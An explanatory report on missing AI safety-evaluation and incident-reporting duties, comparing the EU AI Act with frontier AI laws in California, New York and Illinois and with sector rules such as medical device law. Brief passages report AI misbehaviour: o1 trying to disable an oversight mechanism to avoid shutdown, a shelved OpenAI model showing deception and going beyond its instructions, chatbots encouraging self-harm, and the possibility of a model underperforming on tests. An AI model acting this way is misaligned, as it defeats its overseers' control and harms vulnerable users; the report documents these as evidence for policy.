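# The regulatory gap left by AI without mandatory safety evaluation or incident reporting, and the laws written to fill it

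## Safety duties on AI and what a gap in them means

A safety duty on artificial intelligence is a legal obligation to test an AI system for the harm it could do, to tell an authority when the system fails, or to let an outside party check the developer's work. The European Union's AI Act contains such duties, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois contain narrower ones. A regulatory gap is a risk or activity for which there is no legal duty, or only one that nobody can enforce. What would close a gap depends on which duty is missing and who would bear it.

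### What each duty produces

Safety evaluation produces evidence before harm occurs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines it roughly as testing a model or product for what it can do, where it fails and what damage could follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, takes an example from the system card (a published account of a model's testing) for OpenAI's o1 model. Testers led o1 to believe that its operators were monitoring it and would shut it down if it acted on its goal. In 5% of those tests, it attempted to deactivate the oversight mechanism. Because the finding came from a test, it was available to act on before the behaviour had harmed anyone.

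A law can require certificates without requiring a test, because checking a developer's paperwork is different from testing its model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold.

Testers can look only for failures they have thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a system is in use, it may behave in ways that no test revealed, attackers target it, and users put it to purposes nobody planned for. Incident reporting is meant to catch these cases by producing evidence after a failure and passing it to someone who can compare it with other failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a regulator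 can define an incident by the damage to life, property or finances, and so learn of new dangers without having listed their causes in advance.

The designer of a reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report contains, who sends it and who receives it. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three channels for reports: organisations that the law requires to report, individuals and groups that it permits and encourages to report, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs. Human reports are still needed alongside automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

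Evaluation and incident reporting both have the weakness that the developer usually holds the evidence, since it runs the tests and sees the logs. Independent oversight lets someone else check that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the tobacco industry to show why this matters. In 1954, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while privately funding research that reinforced the link to disease. Even a far less cynical AI developer will sometimes err in its own favour if it grades its own tests and decides which failures to mention.

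Oversight can come from a regulator with legal powers or from an independent audit, in which a party the developer does not control checks compliance with a stated standard. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits of frontier models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### One model, three products

Suppose a company trains one large language model and sells access to it. A second company builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, a third into an app that tutors schoolchildren, and a fourth into a chatbot that answers patients' questions for a hospital.

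The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and one model can be used in several systems. It calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform many different tasks and developers can integrate it into many products. A system is what people use, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, data connections and whatever else the product needs. The European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it also counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

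The Act then sorts the parties by what they do. Under Article 3, as reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The company that trained the model is therefore the model's provider, and the three firms that built systems on it are providers of those systems, which the Act calls "downstream providers". The employer, the school and the hospital are deployers. A pupil who uses the tutoring app at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. If the hospital had built its own chatbot on the model and launched it under its own name, it would be both a provider and a deployer.

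These distinctions matter because dangers enter at different points. Training fixes a model's capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues add that no single application reveals these capabilities, because the model serves so many purposes. If a certain phrasing makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse, a hiring tool, a tutor and a chatbot built on it may all share the flaw, though the hiring firm's own tests might never find it. Other developers' models may have the same flaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites research in which attacks that worked on one language model also worked on many others.

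Other faults occur in only one system. Suppose the hospital's chatbot draws on an out-of-date list of drug doses. No test of the underlying model would reveal this error, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

A duty on the model's provider therefore cannot simply replace a duty on the system's provider, or vice versa. EU law has a separate reporting duty for each. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A system is high-risk if its use, such as in hiring, or its role in a regulated product brings it under the Act's strictest duties. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers that are specific to the most capable models and can spread through everything built on them. Reports about those models go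 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The American state laws apply almost entirely to models and bind the developers of frontier models, which they define by the amount of computing used in training.

### How a gap arises

In some jurisdictions, no law imposes the safety duty. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and the EU, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

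Even a detailed law can lack a rule that legislators later want. In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed the AI Act and identified a potential regulatory gap for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, legislators responded by banning such systems in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

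Proving that a duty does not exist is harder than finding one that does. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had completed a set search of official sources and found nothing. Even then, they do not claim that the jurisdiction's law contains no such provision anywhere. They also left out most laws that do not address general-purpose AI or its particular risks. A confirmed absence therefore means that the search found no AI-specific duty. General duties that they did not count, such as a hospital's ordinary obligations to its patients, may still apply.

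In other cases the duty exists but does not cover the system in question. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the hospital chatbot runs on a smaller model and gives a patient a dangerous answer, SB 53 does not require anyone to report it. If the chatbot runs on a frontier model, the duty falls on the model's developer, not the hospital, and covers only the events the statute lists. The California Legislature (2025) deliberately excluded smaller models, but acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

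A duty that covers an AI system can also be unenforceable. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that supervise AI systems on their markets. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number had notified the Commission of their official point of contact, among them Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and that several had yet to appoint authorities for certain systems. A country that is late to notify may still have an authority, so the list of contacts alone probably overstates the problem. The Act lists employment as a high-risk use, but the Omnibus postponed the requirements for those uses to December 2027, so no authority can enforce them against the hiring tool's provider until then.

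Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. A legislature has to create a missing duty, and removing an exclusion requires amending the law's scope. When a duty exists but can't be enforced, it may be enough to appoint an authority with staff and powers, or to wait for the date the duty takes effect.

### Binding rules, guidance and promises

Binding law creates obligations that a court or an authority can enforce. Guidance explains how an authority reads the law, or recommends how to follow it. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are one example. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, tells companies that these guidelines are not legally binding. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* overview lists codes of practice and four more sets of Commission guidelines, one of which is still a draft. A voluntary commitment is weaker than guidance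 because the developer that made it can withdraw it.

Several leading developers published safety frameworks, which set out how they would manage severe risks, before any American law required them. A company that dropped its framework at that time would have broken a promise but not a law. SB 53 now requires the most advanced developers to publish a framework, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so a covered developer that dropped its framework today would be acting illegally.

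Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions backed by monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, so counting documents without considering their legal force makes regulation look stronger than it is.

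The other 78% may still be useful. Some practitioners cited in the same study expect voluntary commitments to harden over time into common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. Voluntary initiatives already do most of the reporting of AI incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)*. The best known of them, the AI Incident Database, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. But it draws on news articles and other public sources, and the developer of the AI involved does not have to contribute or resolve anything, as the research group Convergence Analysis noted in 2024. A failure that only the developer knows about can therefore stay out of the database indefinitely.

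### What "system-agnostic" means

A statement is system-agnostic if it is true of every AI system, whatever its type, maker or use. Very few statements about how AI behaves are system-agnostic. For example, a claim about error rates or bias that is true of an AI hiring tool may be false of an AI tutor.

The absence of a duty is a fact about the law, so one can establish it without examining any AI system. If a country has no statute that requires anyone to report AI incidents, then no such statute covers the hiring tool, the tutoring app or the hospital chatbot used there, and the same would be true of a system released there tomorrow.

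When no law imposes a particular safety duty, all AI systems in that jurisdiction are in the same position, but only for that duty and only until the law changes. Once a legislature passes a law with a threshold, whether the duty covers the hospital chatbot depends on which model it runs on, so someone has to check. Some enforcement gaps also affect all systems alike. If a country has not appointed an authority, every system that the authority should have supervised is in the same position. If a start date has been postponed, the position varies by system. The EU's requirements for AI in regulated products, for example, begin in August 2028, eight months after those for hiring tools.

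AI systems that are exempt from safety evaluation and incident reporting are not all equally dangerous. A tutoring app's mistakes with fractions and a chatbot's mistakes with drug doses may both go unreported, but only the chatbot's are likely to cause serious injury. The absence of these duties also does not by itself show that no law of any kind applies to any use of AI.

### From the first calls to the laws of 2026

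In early December 2026 the EU's duties on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

- 2021: Sean McGregor publishes a paper on the AI Incident Database, arguing for a catalogue of AI failures so that developers stop repeating them.
- 2024: CSET calls for mandatory reporting to an independent outside body. Convergence Analysis finds no US law, existing or proposed, on AI incident databases and expects mandatory reporting of severe incidents in the US, the EU and China within two to three years. In the US, state legislatures have since supplied it.
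- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties phased in over several years.
- June 2025: California's working group publishes its final report. Newsom had convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, a broader bill, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts.
- August 2025: the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
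- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- March 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)*.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, whose audit duty begins only in 2028, as the law firm summary Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. In the same month the EU publishes the AI Omnibus and with it the delay for high-risk systems.

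## The argument that missing duties leave every use uncovered

Where no law requires anyone to test an AI system or report its failures, it is tempting to conclude that the law protects nobody from AI, whatever the product. In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. One model serves many uses, so its faults reach all of them.
2. Without a legal duty, developers test and disclose selectively.
3. General law, such as liability for defective products, acts after harm and does not produce the information needed to prevent it.
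4. So where the duties are missing, no use of AI is covered.

Few people defend all four claims. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) supports the first three. It traces the emotional harms of chatbots to the underlying language models and to design features such as flattery, regardless of whether a company sells the product as an assistant, a tutor or a companion. It also finds that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting, and it blames a shortage of public information for delays in regulating social media. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) come close to the conclusion in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, where they write that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide were outside any incident reporting framework as of May 2026.

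The claim about shared faults is overstated. JCOTS cites a 2025 test in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. Both kinds run on language models, so what a company builds around the model evidently matters a great deal. But the argument depends only on the weaker, true claim that a model's faults can spread to every product built on it.

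### What developers do without a duty

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It looked for evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar effects. The developers' own reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. The best evidence on motive comes from the study's interviews, in which developers said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell the product or the company needs them for compliance.

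Selective disclosure also shows in what the documents leave out. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models and found the largest gaps in deception, hallucination and child safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The spread is even wider in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), where 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100 and IBM scored 95. These scores measure what companies publish, so a developer with a low score may have run the tests and withheld the results, which would be selective disclosure rather than selective testing.

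AI companies have a mixed record of keeping promises to governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House secured from 2023 onwards. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The scores were based only on what companies had made public by the end of 2024, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. But nobody had set up a way to check, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had kept its security promise.

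The newest evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes, the account left out either the change itself or its direction. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left these unannounced more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%).

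A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed part of it, and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Zhu also points out that a legal duty may not end selective disclosure. California already requires large developers that modify their framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The justification must explain why the framework changed but need not list what changed, so a developer can comply while leaving readers to find the weakened commitments themselves.

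### The 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked at what happens after something goes wrong. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit, leaving 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They checked these against the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

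They found no evidence of formal reporting in 82.9% of the incidents they considered subject to the AI Act's reporting duty. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

These numbers support the claim about selective disclosure much less strongly than they appear to. Mumtaz and colleagues ran automated keyword searches on public accounts of each incident. If a company reported a failure to an authority and no journalist heard of it, the search would find nothing, so a company that had done everything right could be counted as silent.

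A worse problem is that Mumtaz and colleagues measure the cases against the AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems have yet to begin. A company whose system failed in 2021 had no Article 73 duty to breach. They also did not restrict the sample to Europe. The 82.9% is best read as the share of cases with no public record of something that the law mostly did not require.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that failures a company catches and fixes quietly rarely enter the database, which explains the figure of 24 more simply than negligence does.

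Their most striking comparison is also partly circular. They report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest, and they suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance. But their coding table shows that they used the method of detection as one of two signs of compliance with that duty, so incidents that a company detected itself were bound to score better.

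The remaining finding is limited to failures that became public. Outsiders usually found them, and the public record seldom shows that anyone told an authority. Selective disclosure by developers would explain this pattern, but so would confidential reporting.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best counterexample to the claim that developers avoid learning about their models' dangers unless the law requires it. In August, it told Axios that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

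On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

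So OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, but it tested the model, disliked the results and cancelled the launch. Although SB 53 was already in force, the standard that the model failed to meet was one OpenAI had set itself.

The episode is weaker evidence about disclosure. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier that day, and nobody outside the company can know what it would have said otherwise. The episode also involves only one company. In August OpenAI paused some of its model work, days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either company may have been right about its own models, but outsiders had no common standard for comparing the two judgments.

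The claim that developers test and disclose selectively therefore holds in a weaker form. Without a duty, some developers test seriously and act on the results, others publish very little, and the public depends on each company's choice. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, which does not depend on developers being dishonest.

### Law that already applies to AI

The claim that general law acts only after harm fits product liability best. An injured person sues, must show that a defect in the product caused the injury, and may win damages years later. Product liability law covers AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. In the United States, JCOTS counts five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025.

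Consumer protection law can apply earlier, because a misleading claim may be unlawful before anyone gets hurt. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's promotion of ChatGPT leads consumers to believe it has clinical expertise. A month earlier, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot named "Emilie" that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. That case relies on long-standing rules against practising medicine without a licence.

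Regulators can also demand information without first proving harm. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. A safety evaluation duty would produce similar information. But the FTC asked once, about one kind of use, and companies outside the inquiry did not have to answer.

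Data protection law goes further. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess the impact of high-risk processing of personal data before it begins. Articles 33 and 34 require the organisation to notify the authority of a data breach within 72 hours and, in some cases, to notify the people affected. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A hiring tool in Europe will often fall under these rules whether or not it contains AI.

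The GDPR covers only personal data. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose to a patient but handles her data properly, no one has a breach to notify. The GDPR also does not require organisations to publish their impact assessments, so the finding by Mumtaz and colleagues that only 0.4% of incidents showed evidence of one is weak evidence of how often they are done. Their coding table also gives no rule for identifying such an assessment.

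The clearest exceptions to the claim are rules for particular industries. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports arrive after harm, but the regulator learns from them about a defect while other cars with the same software are still on the road. The argument leaves out that acting after one accident can help prevent the next.

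Mengesha and colleagues inadvertently show the value of such a duty. They rank sources of evidence on AI harms and put vehicle crash filings in the top tier, where an analyst can read the number directly from the source. To count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they had to search the AI Incident Database, which yielded two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because some entries describe many conversations at once, their lower bound on harmful conversations in 2025 ranges from about 10,000 to 110,000.

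Crash filings are also hard to reconcile with their statement that most AI is outside "any" incident reporting framework. The statement is about reporting duties written specifically for AI. A robotaxi's operator can still have to report its crashes when none of those duties apply.

### Software that reads scans

Suppose a company builds software on a general-purpose model to find signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to sell it to American hospitals. US law treats the software as a medical device because the company intends it for diagnosis, so the company will normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. For many devices, this means showing that the new product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. That may not involve a new clinical trial, but it is still an official check before hospitals use the software on patients.

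Existing medical device law also requires incident reporting, so no AI law was needed to create this duty. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again, even if nobody was harmed the first time. Hospitals must report deaths as well. So if a fault makes the software miss a stroke and a radiologist catches the error in time, the manufacturer may still have to report it.

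The claim that no use of AI is covered is simply false of this product.

The FDA's device rules, however, cover only the device. Suppose the missed stroke came from a flaw in a general-purpose model that also powers a hiring tool and a tutoring app. The FDA can demand a correction to the scan software, but it has no authority over the other two products, and the device rules do not require anyone to warn the firms that make them.

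### A chatbot that people use for therapy

A teenager might consult a general chatbot, sold as an assistant for any task, about suicidal thoughts. JCOTS cites a nationally representative survey in which 13.1% of American youth, about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. It also cites a 2026 analysis of chat logs from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. The analysis covered only people who reported harm, so the percentages show that chatbots sometimes facilitate or encourage self-harm, but not how often this happens with ordinary users.

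Whether device law applies depends on what the maker intends the product for, and a company that sells a general assistant does not normally claim that it treats depression. Without such a claim, the company needs no FDA clearance and has no duty under the device rules to report a bad answer, even though that answer may endanger the user as much as a missed stroke would. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, but people use general chatbots for these purposes anyway.

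John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, says such tools operate in a "gray zone". In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, he wants the FDA to review any chatbot that crosses into diagnosis or treatment, and Congress to require developers to monitor performance and report serious incidents. The review would extend existing law to products that have in effect become medical devices. The monitoring and reporting rules would have to cover other chatbots too, because a teenager can confide in one that never offers a diagnosis.

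Other laws still apply to the chatbot. The teenager's family can sue, an attorney general can challenge deceptive marketing, and children's privacy law limits what the company may do with a young child's data. None of these laws requires the company to test how the chatbot responds to a suicidal user or to tell anyone when it responds badly. One of two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study would have filled part of this gap by requiring operators to tell the attorney general within 15 days about a death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to a chatbot. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, though the laws vary in scope.

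### Could existing law be enough?

A defender of existing law can accept everything said about the chatbot and still doubt that new duties are needed. Liability gives a company that expects to pay for injuries a reason to test before anyone is harmed. Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. General law has no computing threshold or list of covered uses, so it applies to small models and new kinds of products from the day they appear. The agencies that apply sector law also know their fields. The FDA, for example, is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge software that reads medical scans.

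This view has practical support. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, wrote a guide with three former federal enforcement officials to the laws that already apply to chatbots used by minors. They argue that regulators need not wait for chatbot-specific laws, citing rules on unfair or deceptive practices, the federal law on children's online privacy, and state privacy laws. As precedents from social media, JCOTS describes a $375 million verdict that New Mexico won against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. Chatbot companies have meanwhile added safeguards voluntarily, though the prospect of lawsuits may well have contributed. OpenAI tries to identify users under 18 and gives them a restricted version, and Character.AI has banned open-ended chats for minors.

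The social media cases also show that this route is slow. States began to pass social media laws only within the last three years, and much of the evidence on how the platforms performed emerged slowly, through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. The verdicts came after a generation of teenagers had used the products. JCOTS concludes that the companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective. It also warns that attorneys general often lack resources, and that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law.

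Deterrence also depends on someone being able to bring a case. A family has to discover that a chatbot was involved, obtain the conversations and show that they contributed to a death that may have had several causes. JCOTS itself says there is little evidence so far for general causal links between design features and emotional harm. A company can reasonably expect that many injuries will never lead to a claim, which weakens its incentive to test. EPIC does not regard existing law as sufficient either. With two other groups, it has drafted a model bill that would set clear liability standards for chatbots and restrict how companies use people's conversations.

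General law covers AI least well where there is no customer. Developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this use faces limited external oversight. A model used this way has no patient or buyer, so medical device law and consumer protection law hardly apply. If it deceives its operators, as OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra prone to do, nobody outside the company has suffered an injury to sue over. New frontier AI laws such as SB 53 fill some of this gap, which general law was never designed to cover.

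Existing law is therefore nearly sufficient for the scan software, because its purpose puts it under a regulator that can check it beforehand and receive reports of its failures. It is not sufficient for the general chatbot, and even less so for the model both are built on.

### Which version of the claim survives

The conclusion that every use is uncovered is false whether "covered" means that some law applies or that someone has a duty to test the system or report its failures. No product in this section is entirely exempt from liability or consumer protection law once a company sells it to the public, and the makers of medical devices and automated cars do have testing or reporting duties.

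The argument holds only in a narrower form. Where a jurisdiction has no AI-specific duty, a use of AI is covered only if some other duty applies to it. Faults in the scan software must be reported because it has a medical purpose, and a self-driving car's crashes must be reported because it is a vehicle on a public road. If the company sold the same model as a general assistant, the medical-device duties would no longer apply, even though a stroke patient might still upload a scan and believe the answer.

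This narrower claim holds for any system, but it doesn't establish how much protection a given system lacks. That depends on what the system is for, who sells it and which regulator, if any, already has jurisdiction over it.

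## How laws decide which AI is covered

A legislature that creates a safety duty for AI must also decide which AI the duty covers. It can base coverage on a system's use, the product that contains it, the capability of the underlying model (which laws estimate from the computing used in training), or the developer's size. A boundary based on use covers even a small program if it makes important decisions, but excludes harmful uses that nobody listed. A product boundary adds AI to an existing inspection regime but excludes software that is not part of a regulated product. A compute threshold covers a powerful model before anyone knows how people will use it, but excludes small models. A size threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance even when their systems are dangerous.

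The EU AI Act decides which AI is covered by how it is used, what product it is part of, and how much compute was used to train it. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use both training compute and the developer's revenue. Some states also have separate laws for particular uses of AI.

### The EU's list of uses

Annex III of the AI Act names eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and lists specific uses within each. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of those uses. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and changing it requires a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no immediate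 need to change it.

A system's intended purpose is what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This lets a provider classify its system before anyone uses it, but general assistants are a problem because an employer can paste a hundred CVs into a chatbot whose provider never offered it for hiring. Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer who does this becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Many employers will probably not realise that they have taken on these duties.

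A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the final decision. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks applications for sickness benefits and flags possible fraud, and a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers the software high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment that someone depends on.

A provider can use an exemption, which the Commission calls the filter, if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify. The Commission would exempt a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age, but not one that answers the case handler's legal questions about the same application. It would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports,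 provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. The Commission is optimistic in expecting busy officials to do this. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the official relies on the summary, the tool has in effect decided the claim.

The provider itself judges whether the filter applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combined system. It treats a group of cooperating AI agents the same way.

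Some exclusions follow from the wording of the list. It covers software that assesses the creditworthiness of people, but not of companies. A chatbot that sorts messages to an emergency mental health service by urgency is high-risk, but a companion chatbot is not, because its maker offers it for companionship, even if a suicidal teenager regularly confides in it.

The Act also covers only AI systems, and its definition requires that the software infer how to produce its outputs. The Commission says, for example, that an app that recommends political parties using a static questionnaire with fixed scoring would not count as AI. By the same reasoning, a fixed points formula that a welfare office uses to score claimants may fall outside the Act, even if it does as much damage as a trained model would.

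### AI in regulated products

AI is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already covers and that needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The advantage of this route is that manufacturers in these industries already deal with inspectors, certificates and recalls.

The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products listed in Section A of the annex, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply mainly through the industry's own rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

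The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only helps users or makes a product more efficient no longer counts merely because it is inside a regulated product. In a lift, the definition would cover software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that predicts which floor will be busy. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that AI still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The prediction software would therefore be a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open.

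### General-purpose models and the compute presumption

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. Every provider that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, although openly released models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

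Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can estimate the figure for a typical language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to

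6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This model is well above the EU's threshold and well below the 10^26 operations in the American state laws. EU law would require its provider to evaluate it and report serious incidents, but no state frontier law would apply to it.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. This makes coverage less predictable, but developers cannot be sure of avoiding it by staying just under the threshold.

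Compute is a convenient criterion for coverage because a developer can estimate it before training begins and no one has to agree on how to measure intelligence or danger. A model also can't lower it by deliberately performing badly, as it could a test score. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Better training methods produce more capability from the same compute, and a developer can transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one at a fraction of the cost by training it on the large model's answers. California's expert group on frontier AI recommended combining compute with other measures and updating thresholds over time.

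### When the EU's duties begin

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed starting them only after it confirmed that the standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council rejected this proposal and chose fixed dates.

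The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, as Reed Smith notes. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

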